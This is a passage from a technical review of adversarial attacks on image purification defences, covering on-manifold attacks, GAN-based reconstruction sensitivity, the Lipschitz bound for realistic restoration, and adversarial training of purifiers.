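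Images may behave differently from the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59, while a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't require errors to be as close as the network's were. On the spheres, the attack found no errors when the dimension was below 100, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural image classes have dimensions well below that. Errors can be avoided even in high dimensions, since *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier on the same kind of data.

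Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested real images in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They approximated the manifold with a generative model and ran PGD on the model's latent code instead of the pixels. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for four ways of training the classifier.

| Training | Clean images | PGD on pixels | PGD on the code |
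|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| adversarial, on pixels | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| adversarial, on codes | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| adversarial, on both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |

Training against one kind of attack gave almost no protection against the other. The same was true on MNIST, where a model adversarially trained on pixels had 95.5% accuracy against the pixel attack and 15.5% against the code attack. But the last two columns do not show which attack is stronger, because the code attack has no limit on how far the pixels may change. The code attack's images are also only as natural as the generative model makes them.

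A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues restricted perturbations either to the 500 directions in which images of the class vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least, with the same pixel budget for both attacks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier kept 12% accuracy against the first attack and 22% against the second, so perturbations along the high-variance directions were somewhat more damaging. However, a 500-dimensional space only loosely approximates a manifold of 10 to 20 dimensions, and many images in it would not look natural.

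A purifier cannot help against an adversarial example that lies on the manifold, because even an ideal one would return it unchanged, as in Athalye and colleagues' attack on a perfect version of Defense-GAN. The remedy is a better classifier. Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks succeeded less often when the classifier had more training images, while its vulnerability to ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new data.

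### Why some outputs must fall between the classes

Suppose natural images form separate clusters, one for each class, and a purifier $G$ returns a clean 3 for an input $a$ and a clean 7 for an input $b$. Some other input must then produce an image that belongs to no cluster:

1. Blending the two inputs gives $x_t=(1-t)a+tb$, which is a valid image for every $t$ from 0 to 1. The inputs therefore form an unbroken path from $a$ to $b$.
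2. The layers of an ordinary autoencoder are continuous functions, so $G$ is continuous too. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the output $G(x_t)$ follows an unbroken path from the 3 to the 7.
3. The clusters do not touch, so this path has to leave the first before it reaches another. For at least one $t$, the output lies in a gap where there are no natural images.

No training loss can eliminate outputs that fall between two classes. A GAN loss can make them rarer by narrowing the range of inputs over which the purifier switches from one class to the other.

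Continuity rules out a purifier that works on all possible inputs, but not one that works on every input an attacker can reach. Suppose every 3 differs from every 7 by more than 0.6 in at least one pixel, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3. No input is then within 0.3 of both a 3 and a 7. A continuous purifier could return one fixed, clean 3 for every input within 0.3 of a 3, and one fixed, clean 7 for every input within 0.3 of a 7, blending the two only for inputs near neither. It would be useless for restoring detail, but its outputs would look natural and have the right class for every allowed perturbation.

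The classes may not form separate clusters. In a two-dimensional plot of the MNIST test images in *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020), the 4s and 9s were mixed together. A path from a 4 to a 9 might therefore stay on the manifold by passing through digits that could be read as either. Every output along the path would look natural, but the class would change at some point.

### The theorem on generators

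Defense-GAN and similar defences search for a code whose generated image is close to the input. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) calls this approach "invert and classify" and applies a topological argument to its generator.

They assume that each class has its own manifold, that these manifolds do not touch, and that real data consist of points on them plus a little random noise. The noise gives every point $x$ a probability density $p(x)$. For a threshold $\lambda$, they consider the set of all points that are at least that likely:

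$$L_\lambda=\{x : p(x)\ge\lambda\}.$$

The first theorem concerns the real data. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread of the noise, there is a threshold at which $L_\lambda$ contains every manifold, but no connected piece of the set contains more than one. The exact condition is that the classes are more than $2\delta$ apart, where $\delta$ is the radius beyond which the noise density is below the threshold.

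The second theorem compares this set with the corresponding set for a generator. It applies to a continuous generator whose codes come from a mixture of $n_Z$ Gaussian distributions, and to data with $n_X$ separate manifolds. By the theorem, if $n_Z<n_X$, the two sets have different numbers of connected pieces. As a corollary, the generator produces some point with density at least $\lambda$ although the real density there is lower. A generator whose codes come from a single Gaussian would meet the condition $n_Z<n_X$ for any data with two or more separate classes.

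The proof of the second theorem has a gap because it assumes that the generator's most likely outputs are exactly the outputs of its most likely codes. This can fail because the generator's density is lower where a small change in the code causes a large change in the output. In one dimension, a continuous function can turn a single Gaussian into two narrow peaks with almost nothing between them by sending each percentile of the Gaussian to the same percentile of the two-peaked distribution. The generator then matches the data exactly, and its most likely outputs form two separate pieces, as the most likely data do, although $n_Z=1$ and $n_X=2$. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption that limits how quickly the generator's output can change as the code changes.

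The search can still return a point in the gap between the two peaks, which is a problem for the defence. Every point in that gap is the output of some code, and the search looks for a code whose output is close to the input, regardless of how unlikely the code is.

Jang and colleagues tested this on three two-dimensional toy datasets: two interlocking half-moons, three spiral arms and two concentric circles. Their generators were reversible networks that maximise the likelihood of the training data, with no discriminator. The "class-ignorant" generators had one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. The "class-aware" generators had one Gaussian for each class, trained on the examples with that class label. In plots of the likely outputs, the class-ignorant generators joined classes with bridges, while the class-aware ones mostly kept them apart.

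They then moved points off the manifold by 0.2 and measured how far the defence's output was from each original point.

| Dataset | Class-ignorant generator | Class-aware generator |
|---|---|---|
| half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Making the defence class-aware cut the average error to between 23% and 29% of its previous value. If the distances are all in the same units, the class-ignorant defence left points more than three times as far from their originals as the perturbation had, and on the spirals even the class-aware defence left points farther away than the perturbation had.

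Part of the improvement comes from where the search starts. The class-aware defence started a search on each class's manifold, while the class-ignorant one started from a random code and sometimes got stuck on the wrong manifold. Jang and colleagues later gave both the same number of starting points, and the class-aware version still looked better in plots of the resulting decision boundaries. They give no accuracy figures for that comparison, and none of the experiments uses images or an adaptive attack.

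### A discriminator without labels

If a purifier turns a perturbed 3 into a perfect 7, an ordinary discriminator scores the 7 as highly as a perfect 3, so only the reconstruction loss penalises the mistake.

The GAN loss can also make a purifier less likely to keep the right class when the input is ambiguous. Suppose 60% of a group of smudged digits are 3s and 40% are 7s, and nothing in the images shows which is which. A purifier that always returns a 3 is right 60% of the time. But unless it returns extra 7s for other images, its outputs contain too few 7s, which a discriminator can learn to penalise. A purifier that returns 3s and 7s at random in the true proportions avoids this penalty but is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time.

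Researchers who study on-manifold attacks have the same problem, because changing a generator's code can change what the image shows. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. To keep the class fixed, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. Xiao and colleagues gave their generators the class label as an input.

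One remedy is to give the purifier's discriminator the class $y$ of the original image. The discriminator could then learn to distinguish real pairs $(x,y)$ from purified pairs $(G(x'),y)$, and would give a low score to a perfect 7 paired with the label 3. AutoGAN's doubled labels serve a similar purpose. Training this discriminator requires a label for every image, whereas reconstruction and ordinary GAN losses require none. The label is also unavailable once the defence is in use, so the purifier, like the classifier, has to infer the class from the perturbed image. An attacker can therefore target the purifier's decision in the same way as the classifier's.

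Another remedy is to add the classifier's error on the purified image to the training loss, as AToP does. This penalises a wrong class directly, but it fits the purifier to one classifier. The purifier may learn to add whatever features that classifier responds to, whether or not a person would recognise the digit. It also still learns only from the perturbations in its training set.

A defender could also use a separate generator for each class, reconstruct the input with each one and keep the closest match. Each output would come from a single class, so none would lie between classes. However, this requires one reconstruction per class, or 1,000 for the usual version of ImageNet. Choosing the closest match is also a classification decision that an attacker can try to change.

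### MAD-VAE

Morlock and Wang's MAD-VAE adds class structure to Defense-VAE, a variational autoencoder that learns to turn attacked images into their clean originals. MAD-VAE has no discriminator, but Morlock and Wang compare the role of its fixed, pretrained classifier to that of a GAN discriminator. The classifier outputs the digit's class instead of a realism score.

They tried two additions to the loss, separately and together. The first is the classifier's error on the purified image. The second acts on the codes, and for a code $z$ of class $i$ it is

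$$\alpha\|z-c_i\|_2-\frac{\sigma}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\|z-c_j\|_2+\|c_i-c_j\|_2\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $c_i$ is a learned centre for class $i$. The first part pulls codes towards the centre of their own class, and the second pushes codes and centres away from other classes. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.00001$, the pull has a much larger weight than the push.

Morlock and Wang trained on MNIST digits attacked with FGSM, a randomised FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its first three rows are static attacks. The last row is the attack on the generator's codes that Jalal and colleagues used to break Defense-GAN. In that row, a digit counts as correct only if the classifier is right at every noise setting of the attack.

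| Attack | Defense-VAE | With classification loss | With class centres | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.8 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.7 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| PGD | 97.3 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| attack on the codes | 33.5 | 27.3 | 32.9 | 28.4 |

The classification loss raised accuracy under these static attacks by roughly one to two points, but lowered it by about six under the attack on the codes. The class centres made little difference under that attack. All four versions did better than an autoencoder trained only to reproduce its input, whose accuracy was 19.9%.

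Morlock and Wang suspect that the attack often changes the digit itself. In their example, a perturbation with an L2 length of 3.82 made the image look like a different digit. That is roughly twice the average distance Carlini and Wagner needed to fool undefended MNIST classifiers. If a person would also read the image as the new digit, the classifier's answer is reasonable, and the test wrongly counts it as an error. Morlock and Wang conjecture that separating the classes made such changes more common, because moving a code from one cluster towards another produces an image more like the other digit. They did not measure how often the digit changed. Asking people to label the attacked images would show how much of the six-point drop is a real loss of robustness.

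## Whether a discriminator makes reconstructions more sensitive

Carlini and Wagner's attack on APE-GAN did not show whether the GAN loss had made the purifier amplify perturbations. There is a theoretical reason to suspect that a GAN loss can do this, because a deterministic network has to become more sensitive to small input changes as its input-output pairs come to resemble real ones. Experiments on networks that enlarge or restore images mostly support this, although none of them changes only the discriminator. Greater sensitivity does not always cause more wrong labels, and in one simple case it does not affect the classifier at all.

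### A purifier with two possible originals

Suppose the original is a single number $x$, which is +1 or -1 with equal probability. The purifier receives $y=x+n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the original was +1 is

$$P(x=1\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8y}} .$$

As with the ambiguous pixel, the weighted average of the possible originals, here $\tanh(y/0.25)$, has the lowest expected squared error. A discriminator would learn to reject outputs near zero because no original is near zero.

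A purifier whose outputs all look real has to return +1 or -1. The best such purifier returns the more probable value, which is the sign of $y$. It returns each value half the time, so its outputs have the same distribution as the originals.

Suppose an attacker moves $y$ from -0.05 to 0.05. The tanh purifier's output changes by about 0.39, while the sign purifier's output jumps from -1 to +1, a change of 2. If the attacker moves $y$ across zero by only a tenth as much, the tanh output also changes by about a tenth as much, but the sign output still changes by 2. The tanh purifier's output never changes by more than four times the change in its input, while the sign purifier has no such limit. A neural network made of continuous layers cannot jump like this, but a GAN loss can push it towards a very steep slope around zero.

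Both purifiers' outputs change sign at the same value of $y$, so a classifier that labels the output by its sign gives the same label after either one. It is wrong 2.3% of the time, when the noise carries $y$ across zero. An attacker who can move $y$ by up to 0.3 raises the error rate to 8.1% with either purifier. The more realistic and more sensitive outputs therefore change neither the classifier's accuracy nor its robustness.

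### The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant

Ohayon and colleagues proved a general version of the link between realism and sensitivity. They consider an original image $X$, a degraded version $Y$ and a restoration network $f$ that returns one fixed output $\hat X=f(Y)$ for each input. They measure sensitivity by the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(y_1)-f(y_2)\|\le K\,\|y_1-y_2\|$$

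holds for every pair of possible inputs. The constant is 4 for the tanh purifier and infinite for the sign purifier. Their theorem is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}}-m_2 .$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of real pairs $(X,Y)$ and restored pairs $(\hat X,Y)$. A real pair is an original and its degraded version, and a restored pair is the network's output and the same degraded version. $W$ is roughly how far the restored pairs have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the real ones. The positive numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ depend on the images and the degradation but not on the network. The bound holds with the same $m_1$ and $m_2$ for all networks whose $W$ is below a chosen limit, and a higher limit gives a weaker bound.

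Reducing $W$ to a quarter of its value doubles the term $m_1/\sqrt W$. As $W$ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

The proof rests on the fact that a degraded image can have more than one plausible original:

1. If nobody can recover the original exactly, some inputs $y$ have two separate groups of possible originals. Each group has at least some minimum probability, and every image in one group is at least a distance $\beta$ from every image in the other.
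2. Suppose $W$ is small. Real pairs then lie close to restored pairs on average, and only a small share can be further than $t\sqrt W$ from their restored counterparts, where $t$ is a constant large enough to make these exceptions rare.
3. Because the exceptions are rare, at least one ambiguous $y$ has a close counterpart for an original from each group. The network must therefore receive two inputs, both within $t\sqrt W$ of $y$, and return an output near one group for one of them and near the other group for the other.
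4. These two inputs are at most $2t\sqrt W$ apart, while the outputs are at least $\beta-2t\sqrt W$ apart. Dividing the output distance by the input distance gives the bound. With ordinary straight-line distances, $m_1=\beta/(2t)$ and $m_2=1$.

In the example with +1 and -1, $\beta$ is 2. If restored pairs came within 0.01 of the real pairs they stand for, two inputs no more than 0.02 apart would have outputs at least 1.98 apart. The output would then change at least 99 times as much as the input.

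### Realistic pairs and realistic outputs

The distance $W$ compares pairs of $y$ and output, which is a stricter test than whether the outputs alone look real. The sign purifier's outputs are perfectly realistic on their own, but they occur with the wrong frequencies for a given $y$. When $y$ is 0.05, the original was +1 about 60% of the time and -1 about 40%, but the sign purifier always returns +1. A discriminator that received both $y$ and the output could learn that too few pairs near this point contain -1.

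A purifier with one fixed output per input can imitate the 60-40 mixture only by alternating between +1 and -1, returning +1 for about 60% of the inputs in every small interval around 0.05 and -1 for the rest. To match the real pairs more closely, it would have to alternate over narrower intervals. In the limit, the classifier would be wrong on 3.4% of ordinary inputs instead of 2.3%.

The effect under attack would be much worse, because almost every ambiguous input would be right next to a stripe with the opposite label. Even at $y=0.5$, where the original was -1 only 1.8% of the time, there would be thin stripes of -1 nearby. A purifier trained to produce realistic pairs can therefore lose robust accuracy because of its sensitivity, although the sign purifier does not.

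Ohayon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small, seven-layer denoiser. They drew each original number from a standard normal distribution and added noise of the same size. The discriminator received the denoiser's input and output together. When they trained the denoiser only on the GAN loss, its output zigzagged as the input increased.

They also derived the best stable alternative for this example. The output with the lowest squared error is $y/2$, but its spread is too narrow to match the originals. Multiplying the input by $1/\sqrt2$ gives exactly the right distribution, and this mapping has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.71. Realistic outputs therefore do not always require a sensitive network, although the +1 and -1 example does because a continuous output has to cross the gap between its originals.

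The stable denoiser has an average squared error of 0.59, against 1.0 for a denoiser that draws at random from the possible originals, but its error grows with the size of the input. For the fewer than 2% of inputs above about 3.4 or below about -3.4, it does worse than the random denoiser. It also leaves part of the noise in the output. Real noise is independent of the original, but this denoiser always removes the same fraction of the input, so a discriminator given both the input and the output could still identify the output as restored.

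To make the zigzagging network more stable, Ohayon and colleagues penalized how much its output changed when they added a little random noise to the input. A larger penalty weight made the network less sensitive but its pairs less realistic, so a designer can choose a balance between the two. But the penalty uses random changes, and an attacker would search for the most damaging ones.

APE-GAN's discriminator receives only the purifier's output, so in theory a purifier similar to the stable denoiser could satisfy it, though this may not happen in practice. Ohayon and colleagues point out that many published restoration networks had discriminators that did not receive the degraded image, yet their pairs of degraded and restored images were still fairly realistic. One likely reason is that a reconstruction loss ties each output to its own original.

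### How far the theorem applies to purifiers

The theorem covers any type of degradation and any network that gives a fixed output for each input. It applies whether or not the training included a discriminator, because it does not depend on how the network became realistic. A GAN loss matters only because it tends to reduce $W$.

The bound does not measure how sensitive a particular purifier is. Nobody has computed $m_1$ and $m_2$ for APE-GAN, and if $W$ is large, the right-hand side can be negative, which makes the bound uninformative. The proof also guarantees only one pair of nearby inputs with very different outputs, but an attacker needs such a pair near the image they want to alter, with outputs that receive different labels.

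Sensitivity also depends on how ambiguous the input is. With a budget of 8/255, a purifier with perfectly realistic pairs could switch only between originals at most sixteen grey levels apart at each pixel, so its output would stay close to its input. Enlarging a photograph to four times its width and height is much more ambiguous, because the input has only one pixel for every sixteen in the original. Experiments on enlarging images may therefore overstate the problem for purifiers.

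The ambiguity may be greater inside an autoencoder with a narrow code, because many images can share the same code. Applied to the decoder alone, with the code in place of $Y$, the theorem implies that the decoder must become sensitive to small changes in the code as its outputs become realistic. The encoder might still shrink a perturbation before it reaches the decoder, so this result does not determine how sensitive the whole purifier is.

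A network trained without a discriminator can also be unstable. Ohayon and colleagues discuss a result by Gottschling and others that a network must be very sensitive if it accurately restores two different originals from nearly identical degraded versions, because it turns a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output. This holds even if the network is trained only on squared error. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders had no discriminator and still made the classifier easier to fool, which fits this result.

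### Enlarging images with and without a GAN loss

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from super-resolution, the task of enlarging an image and filling in plausible detail. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked eight networks that enlarge images by a factor of four. Two of them, RRDB and ESRGAN, have the same architecture, but only ESRGAN was trained with a GAN loss.

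Their attack takes 50 gradient steps to find the perturbation that most changes the output:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 .$$

They then measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the outputs for the clean and attacked inputs. A lower value means the attack changed the output more. The table gives the average for the 100 photographs in the BSD100 test set, with an attack budget of 8/255.

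| Network | Parameters (millions) | GAN loss | Similarity of clean and attacked outputs (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | yes | 9.57 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | no | 14.59 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | yes | 15.02 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | no | 15.89 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | no | 16.14 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | no | 19.19 |
| CARN | 1.1 | no | 19.40 |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | no | 26.66 |

Both networks amplified the perturbation heavily, ESRGAN more than RRDB. The attack changed RRDB's output by a root-mean-square of about 48 grey levels and ESRGAN's by about 85, although no input pixel changed by more than 8. The gap is about 5 decibels, which means that ESRGAN's mean squared change was roughly three times RRDB's.

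Choi and colleagues' other tests make it unlikely that ESRGAN's output changed more because its gradients were easier to follow, which would have made the attack on it stronger. When they applied perturbations computed on one network to another, RRDB's similarity score stayed between 22.2 and 29.7 decibels, while ESRGAN's fell to between 15.2 and 18.9. Some perturbations designed for other networks changed ESRGAN's output nearly as much as perturbations designed for RRDB changed RRDB's.

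Choi and colleagues also estimated sensitivity without running an attack. For each image, they added 1,024 random perturbations of at most one grey level per pixel and recorded the largest gradient. ESRGAN had the largest values of all eight networks. They suggest that networks trained with GANs produce sharper textures, and so turn small perturbations into visible texture that should not be there.

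The other rows show that the GAN loss is not the only influence on sensitivity. 4PP-EUSR, trained with a GAN loss, was slightly less sensitive than RRDB, trained without one. This may be because 4PP-EUSR is smaller, since small networks were generally less sensitive than large ones. But RCAN and EDSR, also trained without a GAN loss, were slightly less sensitive than 4PP-EUSR despite having more parameters.

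Even the comparison between RRDB and ESRGAN does not isolate the discriminator. Choi and colleagues attribute ESRGAN's greater sensitivity to its training objective, which was designed to improve how the images look. Besides a discriminator, such objectives usually include a perceptual loss, which compares images by the activations they produce in another network. That loss could account for some of the extra sensitivity.

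These similarity scores do not involve a classifier, but two demonstrations show that an attacker can change what an image means. With a budget of 16/255, Choi and colleagues perturbed a small photograph of a scorecard so that ESRGAN turned an 87 into an 89 when enlarging it. All 20 people they asked read it as 89. A similar attack on 4PP-EUSR made a man's open eyes look half closed, and 10 of 20 people saw them as closed. Both networks were trained with a GAN loss, but Choi and colleagues do not report the same demonstrations on a network trained without one.

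Ohayon and colleagues tested their theorem on 14 super-resolution networks, including RRDB and ESRGAN. They attacked each network by changing each input pixel by at most one grey level, then divided the change in the output by the change in the input. They averaged this ratio over many images to measure whether the network is sensitive in general, rather than at a single unlucky point. To estimate $W$, they compared the features that a standard image classifier extracts from real and restored pairs.

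The networks with the most realistic pairs were also the most sensitive on all three types of degraded image tested. Networks that lie far from this tradeoff are shown separately from the main plots. These outliers need not contradict the theorem, because it allows a network to be both unrealistic and sensitive. But they do mean that the tradeoff describes the best networks rather than a trend that every network follows.

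### Steering a restored face

Ohayon and colleagues also placed a classifier after the restoration network, which makes the test more like an attack on a purifier. They took 1,000 photographs of faces, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and added noise. GFPGAN, a face restoration network trained with a discriminator, then enlarged the images to 512 by 512 pixels. For comparison, they trained an RRDB network on the same task using only L1 loss, the absolute difference between output and original.

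The attack aimed to make a classifier output "female" for the restored face, using 100 steps and a budget of 16/255. A different classifier then labelled the results, which reduces the chance that the attack merely exploited a quirk of the first. This second classifier labelled 61.2% of the original photographs "female".

| Share of all 1,000 images | GFPGAN | RRDB with L1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| "female" before the attack | 63.3% | 59.1% |
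| "female" after the attack | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| changed from "male" to "female" | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| changed from "female" to "male" | 0.4% | 7.5% |

The attack changed GFPGAN's outputs in the intended direction, sometimes by adding make-up or jewellery. Of the faces that GFPGAN had restored as "male", about 25% became "female", compared with about 13% for RRDB. Ohayon and colleagues conclude that RRDB is robust to this attack.

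The last two rows complicate that conclusion. Added together, they show that the attack changed the label of slightly more of RRDB's images (12.8%) than GFPGAN's (9.7%), even though it produced the attacker's chosen label more often against GFPGAN. Ohayon and colleagues saw no obvious visual reason for RRDB's changes, and suspect that many came from faces on which the classifier was almost undecided. If a purifier's blurred outputs often leave the classifier undecided, that is also a weakness, because every wrong label lowers robust accuracy.

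A second experiment used attacks meant to make the faces look older. The classifier's average age estimate rose by 6.5 years for GFPGAN and 3.9 years for RRDB. But before the attack, its estimates for RRDB's blurred faces varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.0 years compared with 5.9 for GFPGAN. Both attacks therefore raised the average by about one standard deviation.

GFPGAN and RRDB differ in more than the discriminator. They have different architectures, and RRDB was trained with only the L1 loss. Ohayon and colleagues also used a later release of GFPGAN than the one whose training settings they copied. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can steer a network that produces realistic faces, but weaker evidence that the discriminator is responsible.

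### Attacks on the code of a VAE-GAN

Variational autoencoders with and without a GAN loss are closer to the purifiers in published defences. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, attacked both kinds, using digits, faces and photographs of house numbers. In their scenario, an attacker slightly alters a harmless picture so that when a sender compresses it with the encoder, the receiver decodes a different picture that the attacker chose.

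An attacker can find the perturbation in any of three ways. The first is to train a classifier on the autoencoder's codes and apply an ordinary attack to the encoder and classifier together. The second is to adjust the input until its reconstruction matches the reconstruction of a target image. The third is to search, without using the decoder, for a small change that gives the input nearly the same code as the target.

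All three attacks fooled both kinds of autoencoder, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The attack through a classifier produced less convincing images. Kos and colleagues attribute this to codes that the classifier labels confidently but that are far from any in the training data, so the decoder cannot turn them into plausible images. The survey cites these attacks as a reason not to assume that a generative model makes a good defence.

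The attack on the code shows why a discriminator may give little protection. Once the altered image has nearly the same code as the target, the decoder will produce something close to the target's reconstruction, whatever loss it was trained on. In a VAE-GAN, the discriminator mainly affects the decoder, and making the decoder's output more realistic would only make the wrong reconstruction more convincing. Stopping the attack would require making the encoder less sensitive to small changes in the image.

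Yuan and colleagues report that Tabacof and colleagues found adversarial examples much harder to produce for autoencoders than for classifiers. According to Kos and colleagues, Tabacof's group also tried to attack the reconstruction directly but only made it blurrier, whereas a similar attack by Kos and colleagues was very successful. Different experimental settings may explain this, but Tabacof's group did not fully describe theirs.

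An attack on a classifier behind a purifier has an easier goal than either group's attack. Kos and colleagues' attacker wanted the whole reconstruction to match a chosen picture, but an attacker who wants a wrong label needs to change only the features the classifier relies on.

### RemedyGS and latent image generators

RemedyGS, the defence for systems that build 3D scenes from photographs, uses a discriminator, which receives the purifier's code along with the image, to restore detail that the purifier had blurred. Li and colleagues first trained the purifier on squared error, then trained the discriminator on the purifier's outputs, and finally alternated between updating the two.

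The final stage reduced a measure of perceptual difference between the finished scenes and the real ones by 5 to 16%, depending on the scene. But that stage also trained the purifier directly to reduce this measure, so the discriminator may have contributed little to the improvement.

The attacker adds rough texture to the photographs to make the 3D system use more memory and computing time. A discriminator discourages smooth, blurred outputs, so the purifier learns to put texture back. If the purifier were so sensitive that small perturbations made it add too much texture, the attacker could use them to get round the defence.

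Li and colleagues' adaptive test does not check for this. They assumed that an attacker who knew about the defence would try to keep the altered photographs statistically close to the clean ones, so they added a term for this to the attack. The attack was still static, because it maximised texture in the photographs before purification and did not compute gradients through the purifier.

RemedyGS worked well against this attack. In one scene, the attack increased the number of elements in the 3D model from 495,000 to 901,000, and purification reduced it to 485,000. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with a purifier trained without the discriminator, and they did not report the number of elements when they compared purifier designs.

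Autoencoders are more commonly used in latent image generators, which generate a short code that the autoencoder's decoder turns into a picture. These autoencoders are usually trained with a discriminator. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragile Reconstruction* that attacks at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of reconstruction-based detectors of generated images to nearly 0%, including one detector that uses only such an autoencoder. This result measures how easily the detectors fail, not how much the autoencoder's output changes, and it does not isolate the discriminator's effect.

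### Randomised reconstruction

A purifier can avoid the lower bound by randomizing its output. The theorem assumes that each input has one fixed output, so a network can match the real pairs of inputs and originals only by producing different originals from different inputs. A random purifier can return different originals for the same input, so it can match those pairs without becoming highly sensitive to small changes in the input.

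In the example with +1 and -1, such a purifier returns +1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-8y})$ and -1 otherwise. The pairs it produces have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. When an attacker moves $y$ from -0.05 to 0.05, the chance of +1 rises only from 40% to 60%. The average output rises by 0.39, the same amount as the tanh purifier's output.

Ohayon and colleagues demonstrated the problem with fixed outputs by perturbing a single small photograph in several ways, each by at most 8/255, to make GFPGAN's outputs differ from one another as much as possible. The restored faces differed in hair and apparent gender, yet all seemed to fit the photograph. An attacker can therefore choose among the plausible originals when a network always gives the same output for the same input, but has less control when the output is random because the choice then depends partly on chance.

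But randomness also lowers accuracy. The table compares three purifiers on the same example, with a classifier that labels each output by its sign. The attacker can move $y$ by up to 0.3.

| Purifier | Average squared error | Wrong labels without an attack | Wrong labels under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(y/0.25)$ | 0.069 | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| sign of $y$ | 0.091 | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| random draw | 0.137 | 3.4% | 10.1% |

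The random purifier does worst in every column. It sometimes returns the less probable original even when the other is clearly more probable given the input. The only other way to match the real pairs is the fixed purifier with alternating stripes, which would do much worse under attack. But a defender who cares only about labels has no reason to match the real pairs.

Averaging or voting over many draws reduces the random errors but makes the output fixed again. The average approaches the tanh purifier's output, and a majority vote approaches the sign purifier's, including its jump at zero. If the purifier uses a single draw per input, an attacker can resubmit the same input until an error occurs. At $y=0.5$, the random purifier returns -1 only 1.8% of the time, but 100 submissions give an 84% chance of at least one -1, without any perturbation.

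Training a purifier to be random is also difficult. Ohayon and colleagues note that restoration networks trained with a GAN loss often learn to ignore their random input and give nearly the same output every time. Many designers therefore leave it out. Some users also want a fixed output. A radiologist, for example, would not want two different images from the same scan.

There is a little evidence that randomness helps in practice. Yuan and colleagues report that Tabacof and colleagues found a variational autoencoder, which draws its code at random, slightly more robust than an ordinary autoencoder. The two models also differ in their training loss, so the random draw may not be the cause. A fair test of a random purifier would compare it with a fixed purifier of the same design and let the attacker average gradients over many draws.

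## Training the autoencoder on attacks against the whole system

Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN on attacks computed without the purifier, so its training included no perturbations designed to get past it. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* attributes the weakness of earlier purifiers to this choice of training attacks, and to designers ignoring the purifier's own vulnerability. The remedy is to train the purifier adversarially, computing the attacks on the purifier and classifier together and recomputing them as the purifier changes. Researchers have done this with and without a discriminator, and robust accuracy rose in both cases.

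### How the training works

Let $\phi$ stand for the purifier's parameters. With the classifier $F$ frozen, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(F(G_\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the purifier's parameters in place of the classifier's. PGD or a similar attack computes gradients through both the purifier and the classifier, but each training update changes only the purifier.

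The small example shows why this helps. Its purifier shrinks changes in one feature and triples changes in another. Attacks on the classifier alone use only the first feature, so training the purifier on them provides no signal against amplifying the second. An attack on the whole system uses the second feature, and the next update reduces the amplification.

Unlike APE-GAN's combined loss, this objective includes a search for damaging inputs, so it directly addresses the premise that an attacker cannot steer the reconstruction towards a wrong class. It provides no guarantee, because gradient steps only approximate the inner maximum. Recomputing attacks also usually takes 10 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2019).

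### Attacks on the reconstruction

The inner attack can instead maximise the reconstruction error, $\|G_\phi(x+\delta)-x\|_2^2$. This needs no labels or classifier, but a purifier can keep this error low and still let through perturbations that change the predicted label.

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, used this target for networks that recover an image $x$ from a limited set of linear measurements $Ax$, as some medical scanners do. Their loss adds the error under the worst perturbation of the measurements to the ordinary error:

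$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\Big[\|f_\theta(Ax)-x\|_2^2+\lambda\|f_\theta(Ax+\delta)-x\|_2^2\Big].$$

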